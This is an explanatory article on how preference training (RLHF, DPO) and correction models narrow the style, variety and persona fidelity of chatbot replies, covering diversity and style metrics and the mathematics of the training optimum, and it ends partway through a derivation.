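# How Preference Training and Correction Models Affect Style and Persona in Generated Text

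## How preference training and correction models work, and what could change in the text

Preference training is a step in making a chatbot. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust a language model so that it writes more like the better answers and less like the others. A correction model is a second language model that rewrites the chatbot's finished answers. Developers use both to make answers more helpful, more honest and less harmful. Both can also change an answer's style, including its length, vocabulary, punctuation, structure and formality. Preference training can do this because whoever picks the more helpful answer also picks its style.

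Suppose a friend asks Dana whether she is coming to dinner on Saturday. Dana texts in a few casual words, so she types "ya prob, what time". An assistant replying for her might thank the friend for the kind invitation, write that Saturday sounds wonderful, and ask in a full sentence when to arrive. That reply says nearly the same thing, except that it leaves out the "prob", but nobody who knows Dana would believe she wrote it. Ding and Ito (2025) built the *YNTP-100* benchmark around this kind of situation. They had 100 people chat over five days with characters run by a language model, then tested how well various models could predict each person's replies on the fifth day.

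### From base model to assistant

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and a saved copy of the model from every stage. The first phase of its training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A base model has no settled way of writing. Given ten of Dana's messages, it will tend to continue in the same style, because it has learned only to continue text. For the same reason, it is unreliable at following instructions. Turning it into an assistant is called post-training.

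Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People or other language models write example answers, and the base model learns to imitate them. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For Olmo 3, a program checks mathematical answers against a reference, runs code against tests, and checks whether a reply meets the constraints in its prompt. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scores the reply's quality from 0 to 1. Like human preferences, that score can reward a style of writing.

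*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The training recipe has expanded considerably since then.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts; contractors wrote the example answers | About 2.15 million prompts; GPT-4.1 and other models supplied many of the answers |
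| Preferences | About 33,000 prompts; contractors ranked the answers | About 260,000 pairs; the ranking came from the size of the model that wrote each answer, or from GPT-4.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts; a model of the contractors' preferences gave the score | About 172,000 prompts; checking programs and a model judge gave the score |

Few human writers remain in the right-hand column. A model trained on GPT-4.1's answers during SFT learns a chatbot's prose before preference training begins.

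Not every developer follows this order. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO, explained below) and reinforcement learning as the usual methods, but their order varies. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO, whereas OLMo 2 went through DPO first. ZAYA1-8B's developers used SFT and four rounds of reinforcement learning, and left general chat and style to the last round (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. So a result about DPO in one model family may not apply to another, and a bland chatbot is not by itself evidence against preference training.

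### Preference pairs and their judges

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In Dana's case, the prompt is the friend's message, and the two answers are her few words and the assistant's paragraph. The label records which answer was preferred, but normally not why or whose reply it was supposed to be.

The judgement can come from human annotators, reward models (networks that predict human preferences), stronger language models or fixed rules (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*). One widely used dataset, HH-RLHF, contains about 170,000 conversations in which a person marked the better of two replies. In another, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the replies.

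Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors as labellers and acknowledged that their method aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to broader human values. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had, which makes the result less dependent on the original 40. The finding still concerns what labellers like to receive from an assistant, because nobody asked them what a given person would write.

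Some preference pairs are made without any person or model comparing the answers. For much of the Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from a sibling with 0.6 billion, reasoning that the larger model's answer would nearly always be better. In their account, the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. But the answers differ in more than quality. Larger models write longer answers, and GPT judges tend to favour longer answers too, so the chosen answers ran long in both the size-based and the GPT-judged pairs, and the trained model became wordier. The developers then kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. A similar tilt towards tidy headings or a warm opening line would be harder to notice and filter out, because those features are harder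 to count than length.

### How RLHF and DPO use the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, until it tends to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the judges, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

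A penalty limits this process by growing as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, usually the SFT model. A number called β (beta) sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text the reward model has seen, which is the only text it scores accurately, and it prevents the chatbot from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. Loss of variety was therefore a known risk of the method from early on.

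Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can use human judgments indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model for RLHF and collected no new human labels. It also penalized over-long answers.

DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. For each stored pair, training compares how much the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have changed since the start. It then pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a bigger push where the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. β again controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In its basic form, DPO needs no new answers during training, an advantage that *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, highlights. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as RLHF, though the two methods pursue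 it differently.

In either method the model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so if a judge prefers the gracious paragraph to "ya prob, what time", the adjustment also affects replies to other messages, including other people's. A few hundred thousand such adjustments can produce a default style, which the model uses when it has no information about who is meant to be writing. If the two labels were swapped, the same procedure would push towards clipped, lower-case replies, because nothing in the arithmetic favours polish. Ding and Ito, for example, used DPO with pairs that favoured a personalised reply over a generic one.

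### How a correction model differs

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction model that reads the user's question and a chatbot's answer, then writes a new answer, which the user sees instead of the original. It doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it also works with chatbots that a company offers only through a paid interface. Ji and colleagues tested it with 11 chatbots. They trained it on original answers paired with revisions by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators, who followed principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The tests scored those three qualities, but not whether the new answer still sounded like the original chatbot.

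DPO may make the model itself less likely to write as Dana does. A correction model changes the reply after the chatbot writes it, so Dana's voice can be lost even when the chatbot produces "ya prob, what time". The correction model receives only the question and the draft. Unless someone also supplies a description of Dana or a sample of her messages, it has little basis for distinguishing a casual reply from a careless one.

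### Three quantities that "bland" runs together

People who complain that aligned models sound bland may mean that a model's answers to one prompt are too similar, that the personas it writes as are too alike, or that its writing is too unlike human writing.

Researchers measure variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and found substantially less variety after RLHF than after SFT. They also compared answers to different prompts and found less variety after RLHF, but only on some measures. This hints that a model trained with RLHF answers in a similar manner whatever the question. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give a cruder example. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct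 to invent a random person, it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time.

Difference between personas is how much a model's replies change with the information it has about the writer. If it sees Dana's messages and then a retired judge's, the replies should differ, and each should resemble the right person. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying ability in-context steerability and gives the example of a user who wants an email in their own style. The paper compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require this ability, many of which involve predicting an individual's choices. After tuning, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. These figures cover post-training as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training.

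Distance from human writing is a property of large collections of text. Suppose two in three people answer a dinner invitation in under ten words, but a model does so only one time in fifty. A human might have sent any one of the model's long replies, but the collection as a whole is plainly not human. Sorensen and colleagues describe a related notion, distributional alignment, in which a model must match the proportions in a target population, and they distinguish it from only covering the range of valid answers. The commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the word "ChatGPTese" for the style readers have learned to recognise, which it attributes to preference training.

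These quantities can change independently. A model that sends "ya prob, what time" sixteen times out of sixteen has no variety but is perfectly faithful to Dana, while one that writes sixteen different gracious paragraphs has variety but doesn't sound like Dana. Another model could write a pirate and a duchess who are impossible to confuse, both in sentences that hardly any human writer would produce. Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that, on story prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in its finished reasoning version, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

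### Two questions and the evidence for them

Preference training and correction models may narrow style, possibly because they lack context, meaning information about who is writing, to whom and on what occasion. Ding and Ito proposed missing context as an explanation for their own results, in which DPO and Aligner matched people's style erratically or badly. They suggested that alignment applied afterwards, without enough reasoning or context, may wear away a persona and leave text that is "linguistically safe but stylistically bland".

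The idea is plausible, since a judge who has never met Dana has good reason to choose the complete and courteous reply. But there are other possible explanations: a preference for long answers that more context wouldn't remove, a training objective that concentrates on a few high-scoring answers, or SFT on another chatbot's prose. Ding and Ito's DPO results also fit their explanation poorly, because the preference pairs already favoured the personal reply over the generic one.

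The mathematics of the training objective can show what an ideally trained model would do with a given set of pairs, but not what real pairs contain. Researchers have to look at the data and the judges to learn that, and also to trace the origin of the recognisable AI style. Comparing saved copies of a model from before and after each training stage shows where a change happened. It gives weaker evidence of why, because a new stage usually brings new data as well as a new method; Karouzos and colleagues found that the point of greatest loss in Olmo 3 shifted with the data. Correction models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can compare the draft directly with the rewritten answer.

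Persona fidelity is how closely text matches the person or character it is meant to come from. Measuring it requires a standard of comparison, such as real people's replies. However, a benchmark that ranks methods differing in several ways cannot show which difference mattered. Tests in which fully trained models play characters or simulate survey respondents show how much a prompt can still change a model's output, but a failure in these tests could come from any stage of training.

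Testing the claim about context requires experiments that change one thing at a time. If developers only add a description of the writer to the preference pairs, and the trained model then keeps Dana's voice, missing context was at least part of the problem. Lanchantin and colleagues instead changed which answers count as chosen and rejected, pairing rare good answers with common poor ones, and added no information about any writer. If variety returns after that change, its earlier loss is hard to attribute to missing context alone.

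## How style, variety and persona fidelity are measured

Researchers need metrics to tell whether variety has returned, or whether Dana's voice has survived a round of training. They took many of these from older work on dull dialogue systems and disputed authorship, and several depend more on a text's length or topic than on its style.

### Variety of words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). The text message "great, see you" has three different words out of three, so its ratio is 1.0. An assistant's 200-word answer with 110 different words has a ratio of 0.55. The message's higher ratio is little evidence of a richer style, because any long passage has to reuse words like "the" and "to", which lowers the ratio whatever the style.

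In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew words at random from one fixed distribution and found that the Distinct score still dropped sharply as the samples grew. They point out that psychologists studying children's speech met the same problem in the 1940s. Preference training often lengthens answers, so a lower score afterwards may reflect only the added length.

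Their remedy is called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. It compares the number of different words with the number that chance would produce. For N different words among C in total, and a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

EAD = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C))

Karouzos and colleagues average this over runs of one to five words. To test the correction, Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of sets of replies from ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the metric's rank correlation with those ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

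EAD's correction has almost no effect on a single message. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, the formula gives an expected count of about 199.3 different words for a 200-word text, so the assistant's answer still scores 0.55 and the friend's text still scores 1.0. The correction matters when someone pools thousands of replies and the word count approaches the size of the vocabulary. Even then, EAD isn't always stable, and on Twitter data it still fell for longer texts, perhaps because the length limit makes people pack more into each message.

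Other corrections need longer texts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a comparison of human and generated corpora, averages the ratio over a sliding window of 100 words. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients, uses MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its ratio falls to 0.72. *PSI-Bench* leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens because MTLD is unstable below that length. For someone who texts like Dana, researchers would have to pool many messages or compare only texts of equal length.

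Texts can also be alike even when each has a rich vocabulary. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the models' texts had a higher moving-average ratio than the human ones (43.0 against 38.5), although the models' texts were much longer. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which used corpora of eight million words, found a higher type-token ratio in human writing. The two studies used different texts, so their results don't strictly conflict. One possible explanation is that a model uses a wide vocabulary within each text but much the same vocabulary from one text to the next.

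### Variety of meaning

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For K answers to one prompt, the mean pairwise distance is:

D = 1 − the average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate how many distinct answers there are. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowed the idea from ecologists' counts of species. They put the similarities in a K-by-K table, divide it by K, and take its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1:

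Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when all are unrelated. If 16 replies to the dinner invitation consist of eight identical acceptances and eight identical remarks about football, with a cosine of 0 between the groups, the Vendi score is exactly 2 and the mean distance is 0.53. With 15 acceptances and one remark about football, the score falls to 1.26 and the distance to 0.13. The Vendi score is easier to interpret, but Karouzos and colleagues warn that when both numbers come from the same embeddings, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

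A third measure uses an inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both orders of the pair. The diversity score is one minus the mean of these values. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly conflict, as "see you Saturday" and "can't make it" do. A high score can come from a real range of opinions or from incoherence.

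*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared several diversity measures with human judgement. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as meaningfully different or not. Vocabulary measures correlated with the majority view at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78. Language-model judges did best, at 0.90 to 0.94, when the researchers told them what kind of difference mattered for the task. The judges' correlations were lower on creative writing, at 0.67 to 0.87, where people also agreed with one another less.

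That study supports using embedding distance to measure variety in content. It provides little evidence about style, because meaningful differences in the study were usually differences in answer, plot or opinion. Sixteen acceptances in sixteen dialects would vary little in meaning, however different they sounded.

Incoherent text can also raise a diversity score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, note that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. For stories, they multiply the difference score for two outputs by each output's quality rating. A language model supplies all three numbers. This is sensible for story ideas but risky for personal style, because if the model rates "ya prob, what time" as poor writing, Dana's style adds almost nothing to the total.

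### Distance from human writing

The most transparent way to compare generated and human text is to count named features, such as contractions, dashes or passive verbs. Researchers divide each feature's rate per thousand words in the generated text by its rate in a human corpus. A ratio of 6 for "additionally" means that the model uses the word six times as often as people do. In *STEB*, a benchmark of style measures, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested one ready-made list of 390 function words, such as "the" and "you", and another of 96 grammatical and lexical features. Anyone can check these counts, but they miss features that researchers didn't think to list.

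Style can also be measured by how much a text overlaps with a human corpus, which requires no list of stylistic features. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives a base model and its post-trained version the same opening passage and compares their continuations with the human original. It uses two overlap measures to assess how close each continuation is to naturally occurring human text. Because the opening, subject area, model family and length stay the same, the difference between the two models isolates the effect of post-training as a whole. In every subject area, the human text overlapped most with the corpus and the post-trained model's text least.

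AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Some use statistics from a language model, such as how predictable each word is, while commercial ones such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their scores seem to track the assistant's style more than machine origin, which makes them useful for studying default style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that further training a post-trained model on ordinary text, of the kind base models learn from, made its output look human again, without any attempt to fool the detector.

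However, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested trained classifiers on writing from 2010 to 2020 and found that they mislabelled human text as the language changed. Asking a chatbot to spot AI text isn't a safe alternative. Most of the post-trained models in *Represented but misread* treated long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of AI. But the AI messages in that test came from current models told to sound like a private group chat, and they relied more on verbs than the students' messages did, so the rule was backwards.

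All these measures compare a text with people in general. A reply could match average human writing perfectly and still sound nothing like Dana.

### Likeness to one person

Length is the easiest part of a person's style to compare. One simple score divides the shorter length by the longer, so a 25-word reply in place of Dana's four words gets 0.16. This catches replies that are too long, a common failure, but any four-word reply would score 1, even if it sounded nothing like Dana.

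General sentence embeddings are poorly suited to comparing the style of a new reply with that of Dana's past messages. Developers train them largely to match texts by meaning, for search and similar tasks, so "ya prob, what time" may be embedded closer to the assistant's gracious acceptance than to Dana's complaint about her landlord. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' benchmark of 40 models and 96 datasets, nearly every dedicated style embedding beat the best general one.

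Style embedding models learn from authorship, with training that moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart. LUAR, a widely used example, was trained this way on Reddit posts. But people on Reddit return to their favourite subjects, so a network can identify authors by topic rather than style. To train their model, CISR, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen therefore compared an author's text with one by somebody else from the same conversation, as *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) adds that they used conversations and discussion forums as stand-ins for topic. StyleDistance goes further and is trained on generated near-paraphrases that differ in 40 known style features.

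No style embedding is best at every task. LUAR is much better than StyleDistance at finding an author's other texts, and StyleDistance is much better at ignoring topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well embeddings ignore topic by adding a decoy with the right subject and the wrong style. StyleDistance got only 44% of these items right and a variant of it got 46%, even though both were trained on some of the test datasets. In a separate test of whether two passages share an author, one version of LUAR scored 87 when topic could help and 61 when it couldn't, where guessing would score 50.

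Authorship and style classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, have the same weakness. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained one to tell two English Bible translations apart. It reached 94.9% accuracy when the passages from each translation were different, but only 55.3%, barely above chance, when they were the same and content could not help. A classifier trained on shared passages reached 86.7%, which shows that the difference in style could be learned.

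A raw authorship score needs a reference point, and *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) provides one for research abstracts. Its classifier has a ceiling of 53.2% accuracy. Abstracts that a model wrote with the right content but no sample of the author's style still scored 31.0%, so an imitation method that scores 32% has shown almost no command of style.

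Researchers don't yet know whether style can be completely separated from topic. Dana may write "prob" only to friends, who are also the people who invite her to dinner, so the abbreviation may be tied to the topic of dinner. Researchers can at least limit differences in topic by giving every writer the same prompt. Using several style embeddings helps less than one might expect, because the six in *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) capture largely the same signals.

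### How well judges recognise an author

A language-model judge reads samples of a person's writing and decides which of two new texts matches the samples better. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on emails and essays by students. Each judge had five samples of a student's writing and chose between a new text by that student and one by a different student answering the same prompt. Topic was therefore little help, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

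| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing between two texts | 89.5% |
| Untrained people, choosing between two texts | 85.4% |
| Style embeddings (CISR) | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, choosing between two texts | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o, rating each text separately from 1 to 5 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, and the four-point gap could easily be chance because only three people took part, on 100 items. The method of questioning mattered more. Rating each text separately failed mainly because most texts tied. With a single writing sample and no request for an explanation, GPT-4o chose correctly between two texts 76.1% of the time. On news articles, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 80% when the wrong text covered a similar subject, so judges use topic as well as style.

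Cho and colleagues then kept only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge recognised best, and its accuracy on the students rose to 96.6%. This selection makes the comparison of methods cleaner, but the results may not carry over to people with less distinctive styles. The test also compared two human-written texts, whereas in practice a judge often has to compare two machine imitations, neither of which may be much like the person's writing.

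The ranking of judges and embeddings can also reverse. Rivera Soto and colleagues ran a small test of finding an author's other writing in a larger collection. A version of LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, a far larger model. Success at choosing between two texts is weak evidence of success at searching a collection, and vice versa.

A style embedding's scores can differ from writers' own judgments of what sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, some alone and some by editing a model's draft. LUAR, a style embedding, identified the right author of the unassisted texts in 45% of cases, where guessing among the 81 would give about 1%. But its similarity scores for the edited texts had a correlation of only 0.24 with the writers'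 ratings of how much these sounded like them. The writers may have missed traces of the model's style, or LUAR may respond to habits they don't care about. The study doesn't show which, so a style embedding is better evidence of whether text resembles a person's writing than of whether that person would accept it.

### A testable meaning for "bland"

Generated text is bland, in a sense that researchers can test, if it is nearer to the model's default style than to the target writer's, and if the texts for different writers differ less than those writers really do. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of two sets of texts according to a style embedding. The definition then gives two numbers:

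Pull towards the default = s(output, default) − s(output, writer)

Loss of difference = average s between outputs for different writers − average s between those writers' own texts

Text is bland when the pull toward the default and the loss of difference between people are both above zero. Suppose the reply written for Dana has a similarity of 0.7 to the default and 0.4 to her own messages. The pull is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3. Suppose also that the replies for Dana and the retired judge have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, while their real messages have a similarity of 0.3. The loss of difference is 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5. Both values are above zero, so the replies are bland.

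The default texts should be the assistant's replies to the same prompts without information about the writer. When researchers compare a model before and after training, they should use one fixed set of default texts, because otherwise the reference point changes with the model. They also need to pool short messages and set aside some of Dana's real ones, because her own messages don't match each other perfectly. Baumler and colleagues made both kinds of comparison and found both signs of blandness in the edited drafts, although their unassisted and edited texts came from different writing tasks.

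| Measure | Can it show a pull towards the default? | Can it show a loss of difference between writers? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, EAD | No | Hardly; it counts words, not whose they are |
| Sentence-embedding distance, Vendi score | No | Only with style embeddings in place of sentence embeddings |
| Contradiction score | No | No |
| Named features | Yes, for the features on the list | Yes, for the features on the list |
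| Overlap with a human corpus | No | No |
| AI-text detector | In part; it has no information about the writer | No |
| Length similarity | For length only | For length only |
| Style embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Authorship classifier | Yes, if the default is one of the labels | Yes, if it confuses the writers more often than on their real texts |
| Language-model judge | Yes, if it sees samples of both styles | Yes, if it compares outputs for different writers |

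Both numbers are necessary because a model can get Dana's style wrong in other ways. It might swap her style with the judge's, which makes both sound wrong but leaves them as different from each other as before. It might also make everyone sound like a pirate, which removes the differences between people but leaves the text far from the assistant's default.

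## What the training objective predicts about style

RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective, which has an exact solution. Given a starting model and a set of preferences, the solution gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would write each possible reply. So we can work out on paper whether Dana's style should survive training.

### From choices to rewards

Raters choose between replies, but training needs a number for each reply. The Bradley-Terry model makes the conversion. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

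P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of zero means that raters split evenly. If 60% of raters prefer "Yes, probably. What time should I arrive?" to "ya prob, what time", the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal model. The reward also carries no information about why raters' choices are split. A reward gap of 0.405 could come from raters who each choose the formal reply 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% always choose it and 40% never do.

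### Reward with a penalty

If a model maximised reward alone, Lanchantin and colleagues point out, putting all the probability on one reply would be an optimal solution even when several tied for the top score. With the penalty for moving away from the start model, the objective becomes:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing answer y, and π_ref(y) is the start model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers the start model rarely gives.

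Both terms are averages over the trained model's answers, so they combine into one:

objective = −β × average of log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression in round brackets doesn't add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper set of probabilities, π*. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is the one that makes the divergence zero:

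π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal model is the start model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from an online course on these methods, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". A large β leaves the start model almost unchanged, while a small one concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards. The effect depends on β relative to the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

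### How DPO reaches the same optimum

DPO comes from running that formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, π, in place of π*, and choose its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the loss is

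loss = −log σ( β log(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − β log(π(d) / π_ref(d)) )

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln(2), about 0.693. Suppose the data contain many copies of the dinner invitation, with the formal reply chosen in 60% of them. The average loss is lowest when σ returns 0.6, which requires a bracket of 0.405 in favour of the formal reply. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms must reach 4.05, so the model must multiply the odds of the formal reply by about 58. A mild preference among raters therefore requires a large change in the model, because the loss multiplies the difference by β before applying σ.

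### How a small majority becomes a default

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the optimum directly in terms of the raters. If a share p of them prefers answer y to the only alternative, then RLHF and DPO both have the optimum

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the optimum raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If the start model writes the formal and the casual reply equally often, the trained model writes the formal one this often:

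| β | 51% of raters prefer formal | 60% prefer formal | 80% prefer formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions. With β = 0.01 and a 60% majority, it would write the casual reply about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

Small preferences also add up across a reply. A reply might involve ten separate style choices, such as whether to open with thanks or end with a question, each with a 60% majority for the more polished option. If the start model chooses between the options evenly and independently, one in 1,024 of its replies will have all ten polished options. If the rewards for each choice add up, the optimal model at β = 0.1 will produce all ten in 84% of replies. This looks a lot like a default style, even if no rater preferred the full combination.

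Slocum and colleagues overstate how strongly the optimal model favors one synonym over another. They suggest that if a person has no strong preference between two words, the model will still choose one of them nearly all the time. Their formula gives that result only when the person has some preference and β is very small. An exact tie does not change the starting model's proportions. With a 51% majority and β = 0.1, a model that started with an even split would choose the preferred word only 60% of the time.

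### When the labels don't say who is writing

Suppose the 60% and the 40% are different people, so that six in ten users always want formal text and the rest always want casual text. The data doesn't record which kind of user supplied each label, so the user's preference is hidden context. The reward gap is still 0.405, so at β = 0.1 all users get formal text 98% of the time, including those who always want casual text.

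About 60% of replies then suit the person who receives them. Making the model more varied wouldn't help. If it matched the population by giving 60% formal and 40% casual replies at random, only 52% would suit their readers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Dana loses her style because the labels don't include a description of each user. If they did, the same objective would concentrate the replies on formal text for one group and casual text for the other, and almost every reply would suit its reader.

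With two styles on offer, this argument predicts the majority's style, which is bland only if most raters prefer plain text.

With three styles, training can favour one that few people like best. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, that the Bradley-Terry model combines hidden contexts by the Borda rule, a voting method that favours options people rank fairly high over options that some people love and others hate. Suppose 40% of people rank formal text first, plain text second and casual text last, another 40% rank them in the opposite order, and 20% like plain text best and split evenly on the other two. Plain text beats each rival by 60% to 40%, while formal and casual tie. If the model initially writes all three styles equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes plain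 text 97% of the time, although only 20% of people like it best.

This is the best theoretical case for Ding and Ito's suggestion that alignment without context makes text bland. It depends on people treating the plain style as a tolerable second choice, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

Real raters disagree. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between annotators choosing between two answers, and note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Slocum and colleagues give a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, but add that much of it may be random error. The labels alone aren't enough to tell random error from differences in taste. Sharpening helps when the disagreement is error, because it works like a majority vote that filters out mistakes, but it suppresses the minority's preferences when tastes differ.

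Putting Dana's old messages in the prompt gives limited help if the raters never took them into account. Suppose those messages lead the start model to write the casual reply 99% of the time, but the formal reply's reward is still 0.405 higher. The optimal model then writes the formal reply 37% of the time at β = 0.1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.05. The reward can favour Dana's voice only if her identity affects which answer counts as chosen, as it does in context-conditioned training.

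### A preference for familiar text

Sharpening can occur even when raters have no leaning towards a particular style. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that feels familiar, and they call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. As a stand-in for familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to a text. They write the reward as

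r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

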